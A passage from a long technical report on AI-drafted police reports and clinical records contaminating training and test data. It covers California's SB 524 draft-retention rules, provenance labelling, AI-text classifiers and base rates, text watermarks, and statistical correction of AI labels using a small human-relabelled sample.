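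After the law passed, EFF saw three options for police: get Axon to change the product, have officers save drafts themselves, or stop using Draft One. Axon seems to have changed the product. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among its auditing tools. Axon's description of its planned style-learning feature also refers to original drafts that remain in their source systems. EFF's 2025 finding therefore no longer describes what the product can do, though agencies in states without such a law may still discard their drafts.

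Keeping the first draft doesn't fully separate the officer's words from the software's. The manual describes several features that blur the line:

- Before the software writes anything, the officer can speak or type extra details for it to work into the draft. Axon doesn't store these details, and the audit trail shows only that the officer gave some. If a draft mentions a threatening gesture, the officer may have supplied it.
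- The officer can ask for a shorter or longer version, or discard the draft and start again. The law covers only the first draft, so a comparison with the final report could credit the officer with changes that the software made.
- Some agencies require officers to change a minimum amount of text. The amount of editing then partly measures the rule, and an officer in a hurry can satisfy it with trivial changes.
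- When officers copy text into another company's record system, they can take up to half of a draft in small pieces before they have to sign the acknowledgement.

An agency could fix the first two problems by storing the officer's added details and every version of the draft, but SB 524 requires neither. The public defenders described an audit trail that would also name whoever changed a report, but the enacted law doesn't require naming them.

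Nobody appears to have published figures on how many of California's roughly 600 police agencies comply. Some had reason to prepare, since KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) reported that Fresno police were using Draft One when Newsom signed the bill.

### Separate archives of human records

Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, proposes a "Data Purity Standard" for hospitals. The record system would automatically give each AI-assisted entry a tamper-evident mark of its origin, either in signed data attached to the entry or as a watermark in its wording. Hospitals would also keep "Human Vaults", separate archives of finished documents that physicians wrote and verified without generative AI. A committee in each hospital would audit the vaults, and developers would use them to train and recalibrate models.

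No hospital is known to have built one. Shih presents the standard as exploratory and concedes that the damage it is meant to prevent is still a theoretical extrapolation. The argument for urgency also depends on the assumption that training on synthetic data inevitably causes collapse, but collapse is much less likely in a hospital that keeps its old records.

A vault would still be useful, though it would have weaknesses. Shih acknowledges that it would hold less data, that old human records may preserve old prejudices, and that verification could turn into rubber-stamping. Departments where everyone uses a scribe would add no new notes, so the vault's cases from those departments would slowly go out of date. A rule against any AI assistance would also exclude notes in which a physician had corrected the AI draft's most important errors.

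Copying makes it hard to tell which notes belong in the vault. A note that a physician wrote without a scribe may include a paragraph pasted from an old AI draft, and it will count as human-written unless the record system tracks pasted text.

A vault is probably best used for testing, where a few thousand well-chosen cases are enough. Even then, somebody would have to check the labels against the original evidence.

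### A stop on retraining

Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, would let AI-influenced records into training but limit their share. The proposed "circuit breaker" works in three stages:

1. The record system tags each entry that includes an AI suggestion, with the model's version, its confidence and whether the clinician changed the suggestion.
2. A dashboard tracks the AI-influenced share of the training data for each model, type of code and period.
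3. If the share in a new training set exceeds a threshold, automatic retraining pauses while people investigate whether AI is amplifying errors or clinicians are simply accepting good suggestions.

Stummer suggests starting at 15% and adjusting the figure with experience. There is no known production use, and no experiment supports 15% in particular. Taori and Hashimoto's formula suggests that 15% is cautious, because when models produce 15% of new labels, the total bias is at most about 1.2 times what one round of training adds. But real records break several of the formula's assumptions.

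The larger problem is that many hospitals would exceed the 15% threshold almost immediately. Suppose AI drafts 70% of new notes and the number of notes written each year stays the same. A team that trains only on recent notes is over the limit from the start. A team that adds the new notes to ten years of human-written ones passes it after about two years and nine months. From then on, the hospital would have to investigate before every retraining, and people tend to stop taking constant alarms seriously.

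An overall share can also hide AI drafting that is concentrated in one department. If emergency notes make up 15% of the file and AI drafted all of them but none of the others, the total is exactly 15% and retraining continues. Stummer's dashboard would show the imbalance only if somebody had set it up to separate departments as well as codes. The circuit breaker also covers only training data. A hospital would need to run the same count on its test set, where the share is usually higher.

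The pause is useful only if a good investigation follows. A hospital can find out whether AI-influenced records are wrong only by relabelling a sample of cases from the original evidence, because a high share of such records doesn't show that they are wrong. It could do this on a fixed schedule without waiting for an alarm.

### Objections to labelling

#### One label for very different uses

The AIAST label is the same whether an AI tool corrected one word of a note or wrote all of it. HL7 defines AI as any computer-based logic that might affect confidence in the data. This definition probably excludes a simple spell-checker but may well include a model that rewrites sentences for clarity.

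Labelling every note that AI touched could make the label nearly useless for choosing training data. If AI drafts 70% of a hospital's notes and tidies the wording of another 25% that people wrote, 95% of the notes are labelled. A team that keeps only unlabelled notes then loses five-sixths of the notes that people wrote.

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police association, similarly objected that SB 524's definition of AI might cover spell-checkers and grammar software. The enacted definition goes on to specify systems that draft reports from camera footage or an officer's dictation, so ordinary spell-checkers are probably exempt. This narrower scope makes the meaning of the disclosure clearer.

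Another solution is to record the degree of AI involvement. *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, a draft proposal from the AI Content Disclosure Community Group, would let web authors do that for a whole page or part of it. An earlier version of HL7's guide had experimental codes for the context of AI use, but HL7 removed them after the ballot. It added a way to record how certain the AI was, but that doesn't show whether anyone has read the text. For now, telling a draft from a correction depends on the optional field labels and Provenance records.

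#### Surveillance and stigma

Stummer warns that clinicians may see tagging as surveillance of their judgement. They have some reason to, because a log detailed enough to show whether a physician corrected a diagnosis also shows who signs drafts within seconds. The police association feared that defence lawyers would use the disclosure to cast doubt on a report even if AI had only corrected its grammar.

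Authorship labels could become less accurate if people expect trouble from them. They can retype an AI draft or paste it in from an outside program, and the record will then look entirely human-written. Automatic labelling makes this less tempting, but HL7's system relies on the software that produced the text to flag AI use, and it can't detect pasted text.

Because clinicians edit so differently, a data team needs to know which notes the same person signed, but it doesn't need the person's name. A hospital could replace names with codes before the records reach the team, and promise not to use edit logs for performance reviews. But it can't promise that a log will never become evidence in court, and Axon's remark about disclosure headaches suggests that legal exposure can matter more to institutions than the technical difficulty.

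#### Storage and privacy

Text drafts take up very little space, although the police association also complained about the cost of keeping them. If each took 10 kilobytes, Cleveland Clinic's 3.5 million scribe drafts would take up 35 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. According to Zur's analysis, agencies across California would together spend possibly more than $150,000 on new policies, software compliance and storage, or about $250 each if the total were close to that figure.

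Recordings take more storage. Fifteen minutes of compressed speech takes about 3.6 megabytes, so the same visits would need nearly 13 terabytes, which a large hospital could also afford. Privacy is the more serious objection. A recording may include things the patient never expected anyone to keep, and a Provenance record that contains the full prompt may reproduce much of the conversation. HL7 advises protecting prompts for this reason. But the recording is also the best evidence of what a draft omitted, so deleting every recording would make omissions impossible to find. A hospital could compromise by keeping a random sample, with patients' consent, in a restricted archive.

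### Whether labels reach the training set

Even an accurate label can be lost before a record reaches the data team. HL7 requires a receiving system to recognise the AIAST label, but doesn't require it to copy the label into a table or a new document. HL7's guide also covers only FHIR, and not two older HL7 formats, CDA and version 2, so a record that passes through either may lose its label.

If each of four steps preserves 95% of authorship labels, only 81% of the labels reach the end. In a training set of 10,000 notes, 7,000 of them AI-drafted, about 1,300 AI-drafted notes would lose their labels. A team that treats unlabelled notes as human would mix these with the 3,000 notes that people wrote, and 30% of its "human" set would be AI-drafted. To keep that share below 5%, nearly 98% of the AI-drafted notes would have to keep their labels through all four steps.

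The hospital can reduce the danger by labelling human entries too. A missing label would then mean "unknown" instead of "human", and the team could leave out unlabelled notes or check them. HL7's guide has no label for human work.

A field test would show how many labels survive. A hospital could run it in four steps:

1. In a test copy of the record system, staff create 1,000 AI-drafted entries and 500 unaided ones about invented patients. They edit half of the AI drafts, changing one known fact in each.
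2. They put the entries through the usual routine, which includes signing, copying into later notes, coding, transfer to another hospital and loading into the research database.
3. A data team builds a training table with its normal extraction program.
4. The testers compare the table with their list of who wrote what, and count the missing and false labels after each step.

With 1,000 AI-drafted entries, a result near 98% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. The testers should report results separately for whole notes, codes and single facts, since a system could keep every label on a note but lose all the labels on its codes. They should also check how many of the 500 edited facts the team can correctly attribute to the person who changed them, which is much harder than knowing that AI was involved.

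A test copy may work better than the live system, where people paste text from other programs and old software fails in unexpected ways. The hospital could then check a sample of real notes, using the scribe vendor's logs to identify which ones began as AI drafts. It would also have to repeat the test after major software updates, because a new export template can drop the column that holds the labels.

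## Identifying AI-written entries afterwards

If an institution has filed notes, reports and tickets without tagging the AI-written ones, a data team can try four ways of detecting AI writing afterwards. It can run a classifier on each entry, estimate the AI-written share of the whole file, check the text for a hidden mark, or use the date the institution turned on its AI writing software.

### Google's watermark of 2011

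Google met the problem early because its translation system learned from web pages that existed in two languages. Some of those pages were machine translations, so the system could reinforce its own earlier errors. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, searched the pages' source code for translation plug-ins. They found that plug-ins had produced 50.6% of the Tagalog–English text they had collected, 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9% of the Galician.

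Their remedy relied on most sentences having several acceptable translations:

1. The system produces 100 candidate translations of a sentence.
2. A secret formula turns each candidate into a string of 0s and 1s. In ordinary text, about half the digits are 1s.
3. The system outputs a candidate with unusually many 1s, as long as it is nearly as good as the best one.
4. Google later applies the formula to pages it finds on the web, and leaves out of training any page with too many 1s.

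If a page yields 100 digits, ordinary text will produce 60 or more 1s only about 3% of the time. A single sentence gives too few digits to be reliable, so the researchers tested whole documents. They caught more than 80% of the watermarked text, measured in words, and wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of the rest. They could make the watermark survive small edits by applying the formula to runs of three to five words instead of whole sentences, but for French this lowered the share caught from 85% to 77%.

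The method could find only Google's own translations, and only those made after the watermarking began. Today's watermarks have the same two limits.

### Classifiers for single entries

A classifier can check entries for AI writing without help from the company that made the drafting tool. Many classifiers use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, because AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human text. This works less well in medicine and law, where a general-purpose model may score human and AI-written text as equally unpredictable.

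*DivScore* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on human and AI-written versions of hospital discharge summaries, medical papers and legal documents, with each classifier set to flag only 0.1% of the human texts. Binoculars, one of the best existing tools, caught 99.7% of the discharge summaries written by DeepSeek-V3 and 68.4% of those by GPT-4o, but only 14.3% of those by o3-mini and 8.3% of those by DeepSeek-R1. A hospital may not know which model its AI scribe uses, and the vendor can change the model without notice.

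Their own classifier, DivScore, adapts one of its models to medical and legal language. It separated human-written from AI-written discharge summaries almost perfectly for all four models. This is a strong result on institutional text, but the AI wrote those summaries in full, whereas a hospital's file mostly holds drafts that a clinician has edited to some degree.

The cut-off score matters as much as the choice of tool. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that, with the cut-off at the midpoint of the scale, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 99.3% for the older GLTR. An institution therefore has to set the cut-off on its own text, which it can do using files that predate AI writing tools. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two commercial classifiers, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays that predated ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled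 these essays "AI", but they made more mistakes when the researchers also counted "mixed" as a detection. The study could not measure how many AI-written essays the classifiers missed, since nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. A hospital that has not tagged its AI-written notes cannot measure its missed cases either.

False positives may also be more common for some writers than for others. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing raised the scores of some classifiers and lowered those of others, although the authors and content stayed the same. The change was large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 classifiers. The paper also cites research in which classifiers flagged non-native English writers more often. If the same happened with medical notes, a data team that discarded flagged entries would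 lose more of the notes by doctors who learned English as a second language, and with them whatever is distinctive about those doctors' patients.

### The same classifier at different base rates

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of AI-written entries (its sensitivity) and 95% of human-written ones (its specificity). A data team runs it on 10,000 entries and keeps those it labels "human".

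| | 30% AI-written | 80% AI-written | 95% AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI entries missed | 150 | 400 | 475 |
| Human entries kept | 6,650 | 1,900 | 475 |
| Human entries wrongly discarded | 350 | 100 | 25 |
| AI share of the "human" pile | 2.2% | 17.4% | 50% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every column, but the AI share of the entries it labels human rises because there are more AI entries to miss and fewer human entries. A classifier that works well in the early years of an AI scribe's use can become useless later even if its error rates stay the same. When 80% of all entries are AI-written, the classifier would have to catch nearly 99% of them to bring the AI share of the entries it labels human below 5%.

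Avoiding false positives above all else doesn't help either. On o3-mini's summaries, Binoculars wrongly flagged almost no human writing but missed 86% of the AI text. If o3-mini had written 30% of the entries in a file, 27% of the entries classified as human would still be AI-written.

### Entries that fit neither category

These calculations assume that every entry has one author and enough text to reveal who it was. Many institutional records have neither.

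A short entry such as "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation." is hard to identify as AI-written because a doctor could have written the same words. Longer templated text is also hard to attribute, since "no acute findings" reads the same whoever entered it. Copying can also mix several authors' text in one note. In one American health system, half the words in the notes duplicated earlier text, so a single note might contain sentences by several people and a scribe.

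A diagnosis code has no writing style that could help identify its author. Stummer describes a German doctor who sees a patient with borderline blood pressure and enters the code for hypertension, because it is the closest available and justifies the visit to the insurer. The database entry is identical to one for a clear case, and would be the same if software had suggested it. Stummer proposes scoring each code on how well it fits the patient's other codes, the expected frequency of the condition and the institution's past habits. Such a score might find doubtful codes, but it couldn't identify their author. Stummer knows of no system that uses one for billing-driven codes.

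Neither "AI" nor "human" is a correct label for a jointly written note. If the scribe wrote nine sentences and the physician added "after a long flight", a team that discarded the note as AI-written would lose the physician's correction. Some commercial tools also offer the label "mixed", but it was their least reliable label on the admissions essays, and it doesn't identify which facts a person checked.

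### Estimating the share in a whole collection

Estimating how much of a file is AI-written is easier than finding the individual entries, because entries wrongly flagged as AI-written and AI-written entries that are missed partly cancel out, and the remaining error can be measured. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates this share by combining the frequencies of many words. For example, if a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences in a new file, about a quarter of the file's sentences are probably AI-written.

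The researchers took the human frequencies from documents that predated ChatGPT. For the AI frequencies, they had GPT-3.5 reduce human documents to outlines and then expand those into full text. They tested the method on mixtures with known proportions of human and AI text before applying it to newer documents.

| Collection | Estimate for purely human text | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 1.8% | 17.7% (August 2024) |
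| Corporate releases on Newswire | 2.3% | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| Corporate releases on PRNewswire | 2.9% | 16.5% (September 2024) |
| Releases by United Nations country teams | 2.5% | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |
| Job postings by small firms | 0.6% to 2.0% | roughly 5% to 10% (October 2023) |

In the tests, the estimates were consistently a little too high, by at most 3.3 percentage points. But Liang and colleagues consider their results a lower bound, because the method can't reliably detect AI text that people have edited heavily. Growth slowed in every collection in the second half of 2023. People may have stopped adopting the tools, or newer models' writing may have become harder to distinguish from human writing, and the method can't separate these explanations. The figures are also more than two years old.

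A hospital could use the same approach, with its old notes as the human sample and its scribe's raw drafts as the AI sample. It would need to check that the method works when most of the text is AI-written, because Liang and colleagues only tested mixtures with up to 25% AI text, and a hospital's recent notes could be 70% or 80% AI-drafted. It would also need to check that the drafts came from the same version of the scribe as the notes being examined, since a new model may favour different words.

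An imperfect classifier can also give a good estimate of the share of AI-written entries if its error rates are known. In the first column of the base-rate table, the classifier flags 32% of all entries. Subtracting the 5% it would flag in a purely human file leaves 27 points. The classifier flags 95% of AI entries and 5% of human ones, a difference of 90 points, and dividing 27 by 90 gives the true share of 30%.

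The estimate is most useful for deciding what to do next. A team that finds 3% AI text in a file can probably train on it as it stands, while one that finds 80% can rule out sorting entries with a classifier. The estimate can also show that many tags are missing, as when tags mark 30% of the notes as AI-drafted but the wording suggests 60%.

### Watermarks in current models

Modern watermarks influence a model's choice of words as it writes. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a scheme that uses a secret key and the preceding text to select a new "green" list of tokens (words or parts of words) at each step. The model then favours tokens on that list. One sample passage contained 28 green tokens, compared with about 9 expected in human writing. The scheme can detect a watermark in as few as 25 tokens.

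Watermarks have recently become much more common because of European law. Since 2 August 2026, AI providers that serve the EU market have had to mark what their systems generate. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires signatories to put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. It acknowledges that detection may be less reliable at that length than in very long documents.

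Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains one system for marking AI-written text. When several words would do equally well, a model normally picks among them with a random number. Claude's watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few words. No word becomes more likely overall, but anybody with the key can check whether the word choices match the key.

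Anthropic applies the mark worldwide, including when customers use Claude through other companies' cloud services. An American hospital whose scribe runs on Claude may therefore have been collecting watermarked drafts without asking for them. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has also added the mark to older models, though on six of them it may be unreliable if the customer changes the word-sampling settings. A scribe vendor could easily change those settings to make its drafts more uniform.

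Detecting a watermark in a hospital file would be harder than adding one. Each company's key can be used to identify text only from its own models. Anthropic has so far limited access to its detector to organisations such as regulators, independent researchers and educational bodies, and to selected businesses that must check their own output under EU law. Notes written before the watermark was introduced do not contain it, so the detector cannot identify them.

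Clinical text also gives a watermark few word choices to alter, since details such as drug names and doses have to be exact. The note sections in the studies at Irvine averaged a little over 200 words, only just long enough for the Code's requirement, and clinicians then changed many of those words. A missing watermark therefore doesn't mean that a person wrote the note.

A detected watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that companies could mark their own press releases as AI-made by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. Light proofreading would usually change too few words for the watermark to be detected. Translation is a more serious problem for hospitals. If a doctor writes a note in Spanish and Claude translates it, the English version carries a full watermark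 even though the doctor made every clinical judgement in it.

### Traces in a trained model

A watermark can also show whether a model learned from AI-written text, even when nobody can inspect its training data. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had one version of Meta's Llama write 100,000 instructions and answers with a green-list watermark. They then trained an older Llama on mixtures containing 0% to 100% watermarked text.

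Their most sensitive test feeds watermarked text to the trained model and records the word it predicts at each point. A quarter of the vocabulary was green at each step, so a model not trained on text with this watermark should predict green words 25% of the time. The researchers scored 225,000 predictions, enough that a green share of 25.4% would arise by chance only about once in 100,000 tests.

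The test detected the watermark at that level of confidence when 5% of the training text carried it. The share had to be about 10% if the testers could see only the model's written answers and not its predictions. When they had the exact texts used in training, 1% was enough whether or not they could see the predictions.

Further training weakens the trace that watermarked text leaves in a model, but may not remove it. When Sander and colleagues trained a model again on human text, the probability of getting their result by chance rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still negligible. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports the same pattern for another test, even after further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that a student model could learn to produce watermarked text, but lost the ability when trained on normal text.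 Before such training, a hospital's new model that learned from watermarked notes might put another company's watermark on the notes it writes.

The test can also wrongly flag a model that was not trained on watermarked text. Sander and colleagues had to exclude repeated phrases and words that the model could copy from the prompt, because otherwise such models failed the test overwhelmingly. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) points out another cause of false positives. If the watermarking software generates several passages and keeps the one with the most green words, any model with similar language patterns will tend to predict those words. The test is reliable only if the watermark acts on each word separately, so it would not suit Google's 2011 method, which chose whole sentences.

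A hospital would mainly use such a test to check a supplier's claim that it trained a model only on human notes. The supplier of the watermark would have to cooperate, and a positive result wouldn't identify the AI-written notes or show that they did any harm. None of these experiments used clinical records.

Text watermarks don't carry over to a model trained only on codes or scores. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark the scores instead. An AI judge graded a student model's answers and added or subtracted 5% of the scale according to a secret set of preferences, such as one method of solving a problem over another. In the two settings with a full detection test, the researchers identified all eight models trained on marked scores and wrongly flagged none of 40 others. The marking barely reduced the student models' accuracy, but it deliberately biases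 the labels. That may be acceptable for the style of a computer program, but a hospital could hardly alter diagnosis codes to make them traceable.

### Cut-off dates and software logs

The simplest method is to check an entry's date rather than its text. A note or code that predates the drafting software can't have been generated by it, even if the note is short or formulaic. For this reason, Liu and colleagues chose hospital records from before language models arrived. They call the collection an uncontaminated baseline, but acknowledge that it doesn't reproduce the mixture in today's records.

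The day a hospital switched on its scribe is too late a cut-off if doctors were already pasting in text from ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022. The coding software may have been introduced on a different date. An earlier cut-off is safer, though no date guarantees purely human text, as the Tagalog web pages of 2011 show.

A fixed cut-off date keeps AI-written entries out of the collection by excluding all later records, including notes that doctors wrote unaided. If a hospital sets the cut-off at November 2022, its newest usable note was already four years old in December 2026. Records become less useful for training as they age, and the loss is greater for test sets, which should resemble current patients.

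Logs can identify some AI-written notes. If an AI scribe's log lists the visits it recorded, a team can match those visits to notes by patient and time, and treat the remaining notes as probably written by humans. This works equally well for short and long notes. Vendors may also hold records that their customers can't see. Axon, for example, produced a list of AI-assisted reports for the police in Frederick, Colorado.

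But a log covers only one product and misses text pasted from elsewhere. Unrecorded visits may also differ from recorded ones, because patients can refuse recording and some doctors avoid the tool. A hospital that introduced its scribe one department at a time has an advantage, because for a while similar patients had human-written notes in some departments and AI-drafted notes in others.

### A benchmark with known authors

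Nobody seems to have tested all four methods on the same set of real institutional records. The existing collections of records with known authorship were made for other purposes or leave out the difficult cases. For example, *Assessment of AI-Generated Pediatric Rehabilitation SOAP-Note Quality* (Amenyo, 2025) compared 432 therapy notes, 144 by people and the rest by two AI tools, and studied the effect of human editing. The study was designed to judge the notes' quality, and it has too few human notes to measure a low false positive rate.

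A useful benchmark would come from institutions that have kept both the AI drafts and the finished records, as the hospital at Irvine did and California's police agencies now must. It would need:

- notes that people wrote unaided, unedited AI drafts, lightly and heavily edited drafts, and human notes that AI only tidied or translated
- short entries, templates and codes in their usual proportions
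- several departments, writers with different first languages, and drafts from several vendors and model versions
- a record of who supplied each important fact, such as the trigger for a clot.

With 10,000 unaided notes, a classifier whose actual false positive rate is 0.1% would wrongly flag about ten, enough to estimate that rate roughly. About 1,000 notes in each of the other groups would be enough to measure a 95% detection rate to within 1.4 percentage points. The organisers should keep the newest model's drafts out of the development set, because classifiers tend to fail on text from models that weren't represented in their training data. Since the notes are confidential, developers would probably have to send their software to the hospital instead of receiving the data.

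The test should mix these notes at AI shares from 0% to 95%. At each share, it would measure how much AI text remained in the "human" pile and the error in the collection-level estimate. It would also count the watermarked drafts that were still detectable after a clinician signed them, and the AI-assisted notes that were missing from the logs.

A classifier that caught 99% of lightly edited AI drafts, while passing 95% of human notes from every group of writers, would be good enough to assemble a collection of recent human notes even where AI drafts most notes. If the best classifier caught only 80% of the drafts at the same pass rate for human notes, and 80% of a hospital's notes were AI-written, nearly half of the notes it passed as human would be AI-written. The hospital would then do better to spend its money relabelling cases from the original evidence.

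## Correcting mixed labels with a small human sample

A hospital can find out how wrong its labels are on average without knowing who wrote each note. If clinicians relabel a random sample from the original evidence, without seeing the AI's answer, the hospital can measure the AI's average error and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gave the method its current name. Mani, Xu and colleagues point out in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that survey statisticians have long used the same calculation under the name "difference estimator".

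Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its emergency patients with chest pain had a lung clot. It has AI-generated codes for 10,000 visits. Clinicians use the scans and laboratory results to relabel another 400 visits, picked at random from the same files.

1. Average the AI labels over the 10,000 visits. They put the share of clots at 12%.
2. Compare the two sets of labels for the 400 visits. In 5% of them only the AI found a clot, and in 2% only the clinicians did, so the AI's figure is 3 points too high.
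3. Subtract the error. The corrected estimate is 9%.

The *standard error* is a typical distance between such an estimate and the truth. The AI labels contribute a variance of 0.12 × 0.88/10,000, or about 0.00001. The differences between human and AI labels have a variance of 0.07 − 0.03², which contributes about 0.00017 after dividing by the 400 human labels. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these two contributions, or 1.35 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 1.43 points, so the 10,000 AI labels helped about as much as 47 more human labels would have.

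If the hospital had trusted the AI codes, it would have reported 12% with a margin of error of only 0.6 points. *Prediction-Powered Inference* includes several real applications in which researchers treated a model's predictions as the truth, and in every one the resulting range did not contain the right answer.

Errors in the human sample carry over into the correction. If the clinicians saw the AI's codes and accepted half of its mistakes, the estimated error would shrink from 3 points to 1.5 and the hospital would report 10.5%. The standard error would fall to about 1 point, so the less accurate estimate would look more precise. This is a realistic worry because workers readily adopted GPT-4's suggestions in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

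The sample also has to come from the same period as the rest of the records, because a software update can change the errors. It should include many clinicians, because the formulas treat the 400 visits as independent, but records from the same doctor may all reflect that doctor's editing habits.

### When AI labels save human work

*PPI++* (2023) warns that the plain correction can be less precise than human labels alone, and adds a weight λ to prevent this:

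estimate = human average + λ × (AI average in the large set − AI average in the human-labelled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the AI labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to model evaluation, notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the AI labels are biased. The best λ depends on how closely the AI labels follow the human ones. In the clot example it is about 0.54, which reduces the standard error to 1.12 points.

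The table compares that AI tool with a more consistent one and a poor one. All three give an estimate of 12% when the true figure is 9%, and clinicians relabel 400 visits for each tool.

| Only AI finds a clot | Only clinicians do | Standard error, plain | Standard error, weighted | Human labels needed for the same precision without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1,320 |
| 5% | 2% | 1.35 | 1.12 | 655 |
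| 9% | 6% | 1.96 | 1.40 | 417 |

All three tools have the same bias, and the correction removes it equally well from each. The tools differ in how much their errors vary from patient to patient. The poor tool's 10,000 labels help only as much as 17 extra human labels would, and with the plain correction they make the estimate worse.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a rule of thumb for the saving. The share of human labels a study can save is about *R*², the squared correlation between the AI labels and the true ones. They tested it on three sets of biomedical data:

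- To compare the shares of two types of pancreas cell, a study needed 785 expert labels without AI predictions and 306 with them (*R*² of 0.98).
- For average blood pressure, the number of patients to measure fell from 187 to 142 (0.26).
- For the share of skin images that showed melanoma, it fell only from 1,334 pathology-confirmed labels to 1,296 (below 0.05).

The melanoma model ranked lesions fairly well, giving a random melanoma a higher score than a random harmless lesion 83% of the time. But only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and at that rate even a decent model's predictions explain little of the variation. A bigger archive wouldn't have helped much. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the benefit of extra AI labels levelled off once there were 10 to 20 for each human label.

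Choosing λ also adds error, because the hospital has to estimate it from the same few human labels. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for data that follow a bell curve, the weighted method is better than ignoring the AI only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human labels. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.05 for 400. The correlation in the clot example is 0.64, well above both.

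A small sample can also make the result look more certain than it is. In a test on protein data with 20 human labels, the usual confidence interval contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the sample, choosing λ on one half and estimating on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

### Correcting a test score

The same subtraction works for a test score, with "gave the right answer" replacing "had a clot". The hospital scores its model against the existing labels for every test case, then counts how often blind relabelling changes whether the model's answer is marked right or wrong.

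The table shows the two models from the earlier example, in which 10% of the test labels were wrong and Model A shared all of those errors. It assumes 10,000 test cases and 400 blind relabels.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the existing labels | 95% | 86% |
| Right only by the existing label | 10% | 0.5% |
| Right only by the blind label | 0% | 9.5% |
| Corrected score | 85% | 95% |
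| Standard error, human labels only | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Standard error, plain correction | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard error, weighted correction | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |

The correction ranks the better model first. But for Model B, the plain version gives a less precise estimate than discarding the old labels, and the weighted version improves precision only as much as about 130 extra human labels would.

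Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the AI that supplies the labels is no more accurate than the model under test, no unbiased correction can help more than doubling the number of human labels would. In their experiments the gain was often well below a factor of two, and exceeded it only when leading models judged a much weaker one. This limit matters most to a hospital that wants to know whether a new model is better than the AI scribe that drafted its records.

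Dorner and colleagues also show why the correction is still needed when the agreement rate is high. If AI labels agree with the truth 95% of the time, a model's score can still be off by 5 points in either direction, and the error can differ from model to model. An error of that size is larger than the gap between leading models, which is often only a point or two.

Another approach is to model the label errors directly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's score from how often the AI judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. The arithmetic resembles the earlier estimate of how much of a file AI wrote. Shared errors make it dangerous for a hospital to measure these two rates once and reuse them for every model. The existing labels accept 90% of Model B's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Applying those rates to Model A's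 95% gives a corrected score of (95 − 10)/(90 − 10), or an impossible 106%. One version of the method lets the rates vary between kinds of cases, but each new model would still need some blind labels of its own.

### Training on imperfect labels

Subtraction corrects an average but doesn't identify which of the 1,200 patients with a clot code had no clot, and training a model requires a label for every patient.

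#### Weighting by trust

The simplest remedy is to keep the AI labels but give them less weight. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, cite recent work on the best weights for mixing synthetic and real data. In the clot example, the expected squared error in the estimated share of clots is smallest when the 10,000 AI labels together get 18% of the weight and the 400 human labels get 82%. Each AI label then counts about 1/110 as much as a human one.

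The result is 9.55%, with a typical error of 1.3 points. Some of the bias remains, so this is worse than the weighted correction above. Collecting ten times as many AI labels would hardly change their combined weight, because the bias wouldn't shrink. The calculation also requires knowing the size of the bias, which again takes a human sample.

#### Learning the pattern of errors

A data team can also use the 400 visits to turn each code into a probability. Clinicians confirmed 28 of the 48 clots the AI had coded and found 8 clots among the other 352 visits. For training, the team would label a visit with a clot code as 58% likely to involve a clot, and a visit without the code as 2% likely.

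This works if the AI errs at the same rates for every kind of patient. If it mostly misses clots in recent travellers, correcting with a single pair of error rates adds the missing clots back across all patients, and the model still underestimates the effect of flights. Travellers need their own rates. But if they make up a tenth of the patients, the 400 visits include only about 40 travellers and four clots, far too few to estimate those rates.

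For simpler models, the team can build the correction into training. Chen and colleagues do this for linear and logistic regression, which many hospital risk scores use. The software calculates how the model's weights should change to fit the AI labels on all the records. It then adjusts that change by the difference between the changes needed to fit the human labels and the AI labels on the relabelled sample. If the sample includes enough travellers, this corrects the relationship between flights and clots as well as the overall number of clots. The formulas don't extend to large language models.

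### Checking records with a verifier

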